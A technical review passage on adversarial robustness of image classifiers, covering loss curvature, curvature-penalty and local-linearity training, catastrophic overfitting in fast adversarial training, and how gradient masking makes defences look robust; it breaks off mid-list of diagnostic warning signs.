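The loss can curve even where the scores don't, because cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* proves that the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is at most 1/2. If the scores are linear in the image and $J$ is the matrix of their slopes, the curvature of the loss along a unit direction $u$ is at most $\tfrac12\|Ju\|_2^2$. A network with linear but steep scores can therefore have a strongly curved loss.

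### A bound on the smallest fooling change

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked out how curvature limits robustness in a simple case. Take a classifier with two labels, which is right as long as the loss stays below a threshold $t=\ln 2$. Let $c=t-L(x)$ be the rise in loss that an attacker needs, $g$ the gradient at $x$, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which they assume is not negative. They also assume that the loss is exactly quadratic near the image. The smallest perturbation $r^*$ that fools the classifier then satisfies

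$$\|r^*\|_2\;\ge\;\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right).$$

A step of length $a$ raises the loss by at most $\|g\|_2\,a$ through the slope and at most $\tfrac12\nu a^2$ through the curvature. The attack succeeds only if these two amounts add up to at least $c$, and solving $\tfrac12\nu a^2+\|g\|_2\,a=c$ for $a$ gives the bound.

With $\|g\|_2=c=1$, the bound approaches 1 as $\nu$ approaches 0, and falls to 0.5 at $\nu=4$ and 0.25 at $\nu=24$. The unit values are for illustration, since $c$ can't exceed 0.69 in this two-label setting. The last column below gives the bound if training removes the slope at the image entirely, which is $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$.

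| Largest curvature $\nu$ | Bound with $\lVert g\rVert_2=1$ | Bound with $\lVert g\rVert_2\to 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | Unlimited |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

When the curvature is high, removing the slope hardly helps. At $\nu=24$, it increases the distance to the nearest possible adversarial example only from 0.25 to 0.29. A gradient penalty acts on the slope at the image, which is consistent with it falling further behind adversarial training as the perturbation budget rises.

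Moving along the most curved direction $u$ gives an upper limit on $\|r^*\|_2$, using the same formula with $|g^\top u|$ in place of $\|g\|_2$. This upper limit equals the lower one when the gradient points along $u$. In a CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.43 between the gradient and $u$, against about 0.02 for random directions, so the gradient tends to lead an attacker toward the directions where the loss curves most. With that cosine, $\nu=4$ and the other values as before, the smallest change that fools the network has a norm between 0.50 and 0.61.

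This analysis assumes a quadratic loss. A real network's loss has higher-order terms, so the bound explains why curvature should matter but does not guarantee anything about that network.

### Adversarial training flattens the loss

The same team tested how adversarial training changes curvature. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more passes on adversarial examples from DeepFool, measuring the curvature profile at 100 random test images before and after. The original network had a few very large eigenvalues and many small ones. The extra training made the large ones much smaller. Cross-sections of the decision boundary also looked flatter and lay further from the image.

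The change shows up in how the network responds to attacks. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 4/255, half the customary one.

| Network | FGSM (1 step) | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

On the original network, 19 further gradient computations lower accuracy by nearly 38 points. After fine-tuning, they lower it by only 4, because the first gradient remains a good guide across the perturbation budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out the paradox that the network is more robust, yet a crude attack now works almost as well as an elaborate one.

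### Penalising curvature directly

Flatter loss could be a side effect of adversarial training rather than the reason it works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by training without adversarial examples and penalising only curvature, a method they called CURE.

The natural penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$, which equals the average of $\|Hz\|_2^2$ over random Gaussian directions $z$. Estimating it well would take many directions, most of them nearly flat. Since the gradient tends to point where the curvature is high, CURE uses a single direction, the sign of the gradient scaled to unit length:

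$$L(x)+\gamma\,\big\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\big\|_2^2,\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))\|_2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty needs two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong training attack, and the team applied it to trained networks for 20 epochs. On a WideResNet, CURE reached 41.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was 83.1%, about four points below adversarial training. On the smaller ResNet-18, the gap in robust accuracy was wider, at 36.3% against 43.7%. Although CURE penalised only one direction per image, the resulting curvature profile was very similar to that of an adversarially fine-tuned network.

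A defence that worked only by making the gradient misleading would do worse against an attack that doesn't use it. CURE did better, with 44.5% accuracy under SPSA, a gradient-free attack, and its accuracy under PGD fell only to 41.1% when the attack was extended to 100 steps. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) later provided an independent test. It introduced AutoAttack and applied it to 49 published models without random components. Thirteen of them lost more than 10 points from their reported robust accuracy, and eight of those lost more than 30. The CURE WideResNet lost 2.9 points, ending at 38.50%, and the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues lost 3.0, ending at 44.04%.

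So CURE's robustness is real, at about 87% of what adversarial training achieved. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that lower curvature is the driving effect of adversarial training. Their experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because they didn't report whether the gradients at the images also shrank. If the gradients did shrink, part of the gain comes from a smaller slope. They suggest that the remaining gap between CURE and adversarial training may reflect higher-order effects or a poor choice of settings. Better training does improve the accuracy of both methods. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) used a smooth activation function and a different learning-rate schedule, and got 45.43% from CURE and 48.79% from adversarial training under their strongest attack.

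### Is linearity the problem or the cure?

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. Using their method CURE, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that making the loss more linear makes a network robust, a result they called somewhat surprising. The two claims are compatible because a straight line can be steep or gentle. The linearity hypothesis concerns how steep the slope is, whereas CURE makes the slope change less from point to point.

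Qin and colleagues put both properties into one inequality. Let $\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$ be the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the loss and its straight-line prediction:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^\top g\big| .$$

Then for every perturbation within the budget,

$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)|\;\le\;|\delta^\top g|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

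The term $|\delta^\top g|$ is the damage from steepness and $\gamma$ is the damage from bending. A robust network needs both to be small.

The two are linked, however, because a loss can't fall below zero. Suppose a step $\delta$ raises the straight-line prediction by $\delta^\top g$. The opposite step $-\delta$ lowers it by the same amount, and the true loss there is at most $L(x)-\delta^\top g+\gamma$. Since this can't be negative, $\delta^\top g\le L(x)+\gamma$, and the inequality above gives

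$$L(x+\delta)\le 2L(x)+2\gamma .$$

If the loss is exactly linear throughout the budget, an attack can at most double it. Doubling the loss squares the probability of the correct label, so a probability of 0.90 can fall no lower than 0.81. A network that is confidently right and has a nearly linear loss is therefore robust. Qin and colleagues proved a related bound on the slope term, using $\gamma$ and the error of a quadratic approximation, and concluded that penalising $\gamma$ alone can be enough.

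This also explains why the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked was so fragile. Although its scores were linear, its cross-entropy loss was nearly flat where the classifier was confident and curved upward as the score approached the boundary. Steep scores let an attacker get past that bend within the perturbation budget, so a linear classifier with a large slope has the kind of curved loss that CURE penalises.

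### Local linearity regularisation

Qin and colleagues turned the inequality into a training method, local linearity regularisation (LLR). At each image, a short gradient search looks for the perturbation $\delta^\ast$ at which the straight-line prediction fails worst. Training then minimises

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta^{\ast\top} g\big|,$$

where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. The method differs from CURE in searching the whole budget for the worst departure, where CURE checks one direction at one distance.

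They first observed that when adversarial training used only one or two PGD steps per image, $\gamma$ rose to around 10 and the trained networks had 0.0% robust accuracy. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ stayed around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. But two steps were enough when they used them to search for departures from linearity instead of high loss, and penalised only $\gamma$. The resulting network reached 44.50% robust accuracy under their strongest attack.

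With both terms and a larger network, LLR reached 52.81% on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training and 50.53% for its variant TRADES. When Croce and Hein tested 49 models with AutoAttack, this was the only one that did not score below its reported accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two search steps scored 47.0% on the first 1,000 test images, while adversarial training with 30 steps scored 39.7%. LLR took 7 hours to train, compared with 36 for adversarial training on the same hardware.

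LLR lost its advantage at a larger perturbation budget. At 16/255 on ImageNet, its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 64.1%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the task no longer makes sense at that size, because the perturbed images visibly contained parts of other objects.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training can go well for many passes through the data before the model loses all its robustness within a single pass. Eric Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting in 2020. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, observed it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around the 23rd pass, the model's accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training,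 jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient is constant throughout the budget. Training rewards the network for a low loss at the one point that FGSM reaches. The network can achieve this by becoming robust, or by bending the surface so that the gradient at the image leads to a harmless point. To track the bending, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment as the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

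$$\mathbb E_{\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big],\qquad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d .$$

The cosine similarity between loss gradients at different points within the perturbation budget equals 1 for a linear loss. When FGSM training collapsed, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradients became almost perpendicular. Until then FGSM had been an adequate attack, since PGD never found an average loss more than 5% higher.

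One-step training starts well because standard random weights produce aligned gradients. The untrained ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that alignment is at least 0.5 for a wide one-layer convolutional network with such weights.

They also reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise. A faint random perturbation switched on about half of that filter's ReLUs, which scrambled the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they found no single filter responsible for the collapse.

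Wong and colleagues recommended starting FGSM from a random point, and believed this helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to the corners of the budget, where every pixel value changes by the full amount. Robust accuracy barely changed (50.64% against 50.48%), so variety isn't essential. A random start also shortens the average perturbation, to the equivalent of about 7/255 instead of 8/255, which makes the linear prediction more accurate. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.35% against 45.60%). The random start only postpones the problem, because training with it still ended at 0% robust accuracy at 10/255.

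Their remedy, GradAlign, adds one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at every budget they tried on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 passes. Training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Unlike a gradient penalty or CURE, GradAlign does not depend on the size of the gradient, so a steep but straight loss incurs no penalty. GradAlign keeps the training attack accurate, and training on the resulting adversarial examples reduces the slope.

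### What sets off the collapse

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe the onset of the collapse in finer detail. They tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy was high at some sizes, such as 6/255, and fell sharply at others, such as 2/255. The network had learned to lower its loss in the narrow region where a fixed training step lands, a pattern they call epsilon overfitting. The loss there can be lower than at the clean image, which explains why accuracy under FGSM sometimes exceeds clean accuracy.

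They also connected misaligned gradients to the Hessian. For a small step of length $\alpha$ in direction $v$,

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\nabla_x L(x+\alpha v)\big)\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_\perp\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2},$$

where $(Hv)_\perp$ is the part of $Hv$ perpendicular to the gradient. The slope appears in the denominator, so the same curvature turns the gradient further where the slope is small. One-step training already computes both gradients, which makes this cosine free to monitor. In one run it began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly parted. The SORA training method uses such a signal to set the size of its random steps, and it avoided the collapse throughout the team's experiments.

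*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* examines the same event by tracking the weights. The direction of the training attack gradually diverged from that of PGD over 200 to 300 batches, with their cosine similarity falling from 0.79 to 0.32. Robust accuracy collapsed only after that, within about 75 batches. To learn why training doesn't recover, the paper measured loss and robust accuracy along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while 69 to 77% of the robust accuracy was lost. Because the loss barely changes, nothing pushes the weights back. Resetting them to their running average whenever robust accuracy dropped on held-out images prevented the collapse in every run of a suitably designed one-step method, but failed for plain FGSM training.

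In both studies, the surface bends before the network loses robustness, which is good evidence that the bending is part of the cause. It is less clear why training leads to this. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM pattern to a backdoor trigger, a signal that the network learns to recognise in place of the picture, and notes that a systematic explanation has been missing. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. These accounts describe what the network learns or forgets, and they are compatible with the geometric one.

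### Is less curvature always better?

Newer work on activation functions seems to favour moderate curvature. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* used a family of smooth activation functions whose maximum second derivative can be set exactly. One member is $\tfrac1\alpha\ln(1+e^{\alpha x})$, a rounded ReLU whose second derivative peaks at $\alpha/4$. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the peak lay between 4 and 10 and declined on both sides. This held for two network sizes, three methods of adversarial training, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a peak of 7, the best member reached 54.79% on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.37% for ReLU and 51.69% for GELU.

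The result identifies an optimum for one component of the network, the activation function, and doesn't show that a robust network needs a curved loss. A network whose activations hardly bend is close to a linear function and can't learn the task well. Clean accuracy in ordinary training also fell when the peak was below 4, which suggests lost capacity. The study computed the Hessian over the weights, so it didn't measure the curvature over the inputs, which is what an attacker faces. It also trained each setting only once, and the standard activation functions don't follow the rule closely. ELU, with a peak of 1.0, scored 43.11%, well below GELU, which has a lower peak of 0.798.

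Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the curvature of the decision boundary in image space, rather than that of the loss. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The boundary stayed close in all of them, and the distance grew slowly and smoothly. This contradicts the early idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. They then calculated how strongly the boundary bends in each direction at boundary points for 50 of the images.

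Adversarial training moved the decision boundary further from the image and made it flatter, most clearly in the directions that attacks use. The training method mattered far more than the architecture or the accuracy on clean images. At every point measured in ordinary networks, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, but on average it curved away. So the boundary doesn't generally wrap tightly around the image, and these networks are vulnerable because it is close.

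These measurements fit the view that less curvature goes with more robustness. However, they compare only ordinary and adversarial training, so they couldn't show whether robustness peaks at a curvature between the two. A flat boundary also isn't enough to make a classifier robust. A linear classifier's boundary is perfectly flat, but FGSM still defeated the linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s, because its boundary ran close to almost every digit.

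## When a weak gradient does not mean a robust model

An attack can fail because the model is robust, or because gradient masking hides adversarial examples that still exist within the perturbation budget. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, lists several ways a gradient can become useless to an attacker: it can be too small, be too noisy or point in the wrong direction. All of these can happen without moving the decision boundary. The main objection to the landscape argument is therefore that a model with weak input gradients can look robust in every test that follows the gradient, even if it is not.

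### The same boundary with a vanishing gradient

A linear classifier with two labels shows how far slope and vulnerability can come apart. Let the score be $w^\top x$ with $\|w\|_2=1$, and let the margin $m$ be the distance from the image to the decision boundary, counted as positive on the correct side. Suppose that $m=2$. Now multiply the score by a constant $s>0$. The cross-entropy loss and the length of its gradient become

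$$L=\log\big(1+e^{-s m}\big),\qquad \|\nabla_x L\|_2=\frac{s}{1+e^{s m}} .$$

Multiplying a score by a positive number never changes its sign, so every prediction stays the same and the boundary remains 2 away.

| Scale $s$ | Distance to boundary | Slope at the image | Curvature at the image | Slope at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2 | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | 5 |

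At $s=10$, both the slope and the curvature at the image are close to zero, but the classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before. Rescaling has concentrated the steep part of the loss near the boundary, where the slope is now ten times larger.

Measurements across the whole budget, such as the linearity gap $\gamma$ that Qin and colleagues penalise, can reveal that a model with a weak gradient is not robust. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, the loss at $s=10$ reaches about 5, while the straight-line prediction from the image stays near zero. In practice, however, a gradient search has to find the point where the gap is largest, and masking can make that search fail too.

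The gradient points in the right direction at every scale. FGSM and PGD normally discard its length, so in exact arithmetic they would work equally well at $s=1$ and $s=10$. They fail when the gradient becomes too small for the computer to represent.

### Gradients that round to zero

Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, has much the same effect as a large $s$. The method trains a network with its scores divided by a large constant, the temperature, and removes the division when the network is used, so the scores that reach the softmax are far larger than usual. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) classes the method as a form of gradient masking that makes the gradient vanish numerically. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated the defense in 2017 with attacks that bypass the softmax and use the scores directly.

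*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why cross-entropy is prone to this problem. While the network still classifies the input correctly, the most useful part of the gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. This factor shrinks exponentially as the gap between the two highest scores grows. In the linear example, $1-p$ is about $2\times10^{-9}$ at $s=10$. In 32-bit floating point, $1-2\times10^{-9}$ rounds to 1, so a program that stores $p$ in this format and subtracts it from 1 gets exactly zero.

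A better loss removes the problem. One option, which Yu and colleagues refine, divides all the scores by the gap between the top two before computing the cross-entropy. In the linear example, this gives a gradient of about 0.13 at every scale.

Masking of this kind can arise without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary image classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one filled bubble, a ResNet-20 gave scores of 49.2 and −48.6, and the gradient rounded to zero. A similar-looking bubble with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 gave a usable gradient. When the team trained the network only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, the gradient at the first step of the attack was zero for all 1,000 such bubbles they attacked.

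They then attacked the same networks with two losses, cross-entropy and the difference between the two scores. The table gives the ResNet-20's accuracy under attack.

| Training images | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Including ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Including ambiguous marks | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
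| Clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks only | Score difference | 100% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

A vanishing gradient is poor evidence for or against robustness. At 255/255 an attacker can turn any image into any other, so no useful classifier can be robust, and the figures of 64.4% and 100% in the last column are artefacts. But a network with masked gradients can still be robust at smaller perturbations. The network trained on clear marks, in the bottom row, kept 92.1% accuracy at 32/255 even when the attack had a gradient to follow.

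### A robustness score built from gradients

Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues published the CLEVER score in 2018 to avoid the weaknesses of measuring robustness with attacks. It estimates how far an attacker must move an image to change the label a model gives it. If the model's output for the correct label exceeds its output for another label by $M$, and this gap can shrink by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the attacker must move the image at least $M/K$ to make the model choose the other label. $K$ is a local Lipschitz constant, which CLEVER estimates from the gap's gradients at random points near the image.

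Goodfellow objected that masking misleads this estimate as easily as it misleads an attack. The counterexample places a rounding step in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network:

$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil c\,x\rceil}{c},\qquad c=255 .$$

This staircase function reduces each pixel value to 8-bit precision, which hardly affects the network's predictions. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, and a random point almost never lands on a jump. The gradients CLEVER samples are therefore all zero, as they would be if the network were constant, so CLEVER estimates unlimited robustness.

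CLEVER's theory applies only to functions without jumps, so Goodfellow also considered a staircase with a steep, narrow ramp in place of each jump. Narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling a non-zero gradient arbitrarily small. Computer rounding can cause the same failure by accident, and CLEVER's output does not show when this has happened.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* replies that CLEVER uses the network's raw scores, which don't saturate as probabilities do, and that sampling many points should reach beyond a small masked region. Using raw scores works for the rescaled linear classifier, whose lead is $2s$ and slope is $s$, so CLEVER would return the correct distance of 2 at every scale. But sampling more points doesn't help against the staircase, where almost every point has a zero gradient, and the paper concedes that layers without a derivative remain a concern. More basically,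 the steepest slope in a sample can be smaller than the steepest slope in the region, so CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the distance but doesn't guarantee one.

### Obfuscated gradients

In 2018 a single study showed how common the problem had become. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. They distinguished three kinds:

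- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step without a useful derivative or causes numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defence makes random choices. The gradient from one run is a poor guide to the model's average behaviour.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the image through a long chain of computations, for example to clean it before classification.

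The team broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, using attacks adapted to each kind. The table compares four of the original claims with the accuracy that remained after the attacks.

| Defence | Kind of gradient | Original figure | Under adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete encoding of pixel values | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing or reassembling the image | Shattered, partly stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
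| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

A defence that randomly switches off neurons also fell to 0% accuracy, and a method for detecting adversarial examples fell to 5%. Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a digit with the closest one that a generative network can produce, kept 55%. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The method of Madry and colleagues kept 47% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and a variant kept 15% at half that budget.

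These results suggest that the gradient guiding a test need not come from the defended model, as long as it points in a useful direction. An evaluator can replace the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation to choose the direction, then check the result on the real defence. If a defence makes random choices, the evaluator should judge its average behaviour over them. If a long computation makes the gradient unusable, the evaluator should look for an equivalent way to pose the search. Athalye and colleagues also recommend counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack in the evaluation, since one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness. An image that survives them all may still be vulnerable to a better attack.

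### Logit pairing and rugged landscapes

Gradient masking can occur even when the gradient is nonzero and the defence isn't random. A loss surface with many small peaks can trap a gradient search before it finds an input that the model misclassifies.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a defence that trains the network to give similar logits, the raw scores that enter the softmax, to an image and to an adversarially perturbed copy. They reported that this raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two methods that need less computation and no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of different clean images more alike, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

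Logan Engstrom and colleagues soon reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet model trained with adversarial logit pairing to 0.6% by running PGD for more steps. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they also found that the loss surface was bumpier than in ordinary models, with small gradients near the starting point.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested all three methods more widely. The table shows accuracy on MNIST digits when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.3.

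| Attack | Logit squeezing | Clean logit pairing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 small steps | 70.6% | 62.4% | 95.2% |
| SPSA, gradient-free | 54.1% | 44.8% | 92.9% |
| PGD, 200 larger steps | 39.0% | 29.1% | 92.7% |
| The same PGD from 10,000 random starts | 5.0% | 4.1% | 88.0% |

For the two methods that need little compute, almost all the apparent robustness disappeared as the search improved. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a loss above 2.30, which guarantees a wrong answer with ten classes. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the apparent robustness of logit squeezing fell from 27.0% to 1.7%.

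SPSA didn't expose the problem. It needs no access to gradients, but it estimates the slope from the model's outputs, so small peaks can trap it too. CURE's good result against SPSA was therefore weaker evidence of robustness than its later result under AutoAttack.

Adversarial logit pairing did somewhat better. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the strongest attack was 10.7%, compared with 7.3% for the better of two versions of adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, its accuracy under attack was 0.2 points higher than that of adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was 4.2 points lower. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the small gains were real or came from the distorted loss surface.

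### A worked case: image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) includes enough tests to distinguish a more robust model from one whose adversarial examples are just harder to find with gradients. The study trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network picks a label for each image and receives a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 otherwise. Half the time, it picks at random instead of following its own probabilities.

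Only correct picks bring a reward, so only they change the weights, and each change is an ordinary cross-entropy step. The method therefore amounts to supervised training on a randomly chosen part of each batch. Training also lasted 2,000 passes through the data, versus 100 for the supervised network, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of longer training from the effect of the random picks.

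The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for a network with six layers. "Adv." means that the team added adversarial training.

| Test | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised, adv. | Reinforcement, adv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 90.74% | 88.50% | 90.11% | 87.63% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% | 25.08% | 38.49% |
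| APGD-CE, the first part of AutoAttack | 15.42% | 16.71% | 24.87% | 36.27% |
| Square, gradient-free | 11.60% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |
| Examples from the supervised network, $\ell_2$ budget 7.0 | 5.81% | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |

Reinforcement learning raises accuracy by 51 points in the first PGD test but by only 0.4 to 2.5 points under the other attacks. The transfer result is the most direct evidence of gradient masking. When Zou and colleagues built perturbations on the supervised network, within the same $\ell_2$ budget, and applied them to the reinforcement-trained network, it classified only 8.29% of images correctly. So adversarial examples existed for most of the images on which the direct attack had failed. Zou and colleagues likewise conclude that reinforcement learning disrupts the search but leaves the adversarial regions in place.

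#### Checking the budgets

The $\ell_2$ budget of 7.0 is 14 times the customary 0.5. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it allows a change of about 32 colour levels in every pixel value. An accuracy of 56% at such a distance would be extraordinary, and the study's own $\ell_\infty$ results rule it out. A perturbation that changes each value by at most 16/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of at most

$$\frac{16}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 3.48 ,$$

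so it also fits within an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.5. PGD at 16/255 left the reinforcement-trained network with 4.18% accuracy. Its robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.5 can't be higher than that, yet the $\ell_2$ version of PGD reported 65.52% at 3.5.

That attack was weak against ordinary networks too, leaving a supervised ResNet-18 with 46.08% accuracy and a pre-trained one with 67.61%. Zou and colleagues attribute these figures to the smoother representations of deeper networks. It is more likely that the attack failed, because the ordinary network on RobustBench has 0% accuracy at 8/255, where perturbations are at most a quarter as long.

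The study gives AutoAttack's budget as 7.0 too, but names no norm. An $\ell_2$ budget of 7.0 would include every perturbation of 16/255, so accuracies of 15 to 36% would be far too high. These accuracies are close to those for PGD at 8/255, which suggests the budget was 7/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If so, the drop from 55.77% to 16.71% reflects a different norm and budget as well as a better attack. The two training methods can still be compared within each test.

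The Square figures may be cumulative, because in every row of the study's table the result for FAB, the third attack in AutoAttack, is identical to the result for the second. If so, 11.96% and 11.60% are the shares of images still classified correctly after all four attacks.

#### What happened to the gradient

The gradient measurements explain why PGD worked poorly against the network trained with reinforcement learning. On clean images, that network's average gradient norm was only slightly lower than the supervised network's (1.95 against 2.16), but during an attack it was much lower (about 0.1 against 0.6). The cosine between consecutive gradients was about 0.8 in the supervised network and around −0.2 in the reinforcement learning network, so the attack on the latter kept partly reversing its own steps.

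Zou and colleagues describe the loss landscape of the reinforcement-trained model as flatter. The smaller gradients fit that description, but gradients that reverse direction from one step to the next are a sign of curvature.

They also prove a limit on how much PGD can raise the loss $J$. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, $\alpha$ the step length and $\beta$ an upper bound on the curvature, then after $\tau$ steps

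$$J(x_\tau)\le J(x_0)+\alpha\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\|g_t\|_2+\frac{\beta\alpha^2}{2}\,\tau .$$

The theorem limits the loss only at the points that PGD visits. A network can satisfy this limit and still have an adversarial example elsewhere within the perturbation budget, as the transferred examples show.

#### Adding adversarial training

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave an improvement that held up better across attacks. The combination scored 11 points higher than supervised adversarial training under APGD-CE, 13 points higher under Square and 21 points higher on transferred examples. Masking against PGD is unlikely to explain all of these gains. However, the combination scored below plain reinforcement learning on the $\ell_2$ PGD test, so that test ranked the models incorrectly.

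The baseline was weak because both versions of adversarial training used a single FGSM step with a budget of 3/255, less than half of what the test attacks allowed. The supervised version reached 19.55%, whereas the 2017 method of Madry and colleagues reaches 44.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255 with a larger network. The gain from reinforcement learning might shrink or disappear with stronger adversarial training, and it was already much smaller on harder data. Against the Square attack, the combination of the two led by 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 points on ImageNet-100, but its clean accuracy was about 7 and 12 points lower, respectively.

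### Diagnostic tests

Athalye and colleagues describe five warning signs of masked gradients:

1. **One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An iterative attack can do everything a single step can, so it has probably become stuck.
2. **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** Extra information about the model shouldn't make an attacker less successful. Transferred examples exposed the reinforcement-trained network in this way.
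3. **Attacks with an unlimited budget sometimes fail.** The ballot classifier that kept 64.4% accuracy at 255/255 is a clear case.
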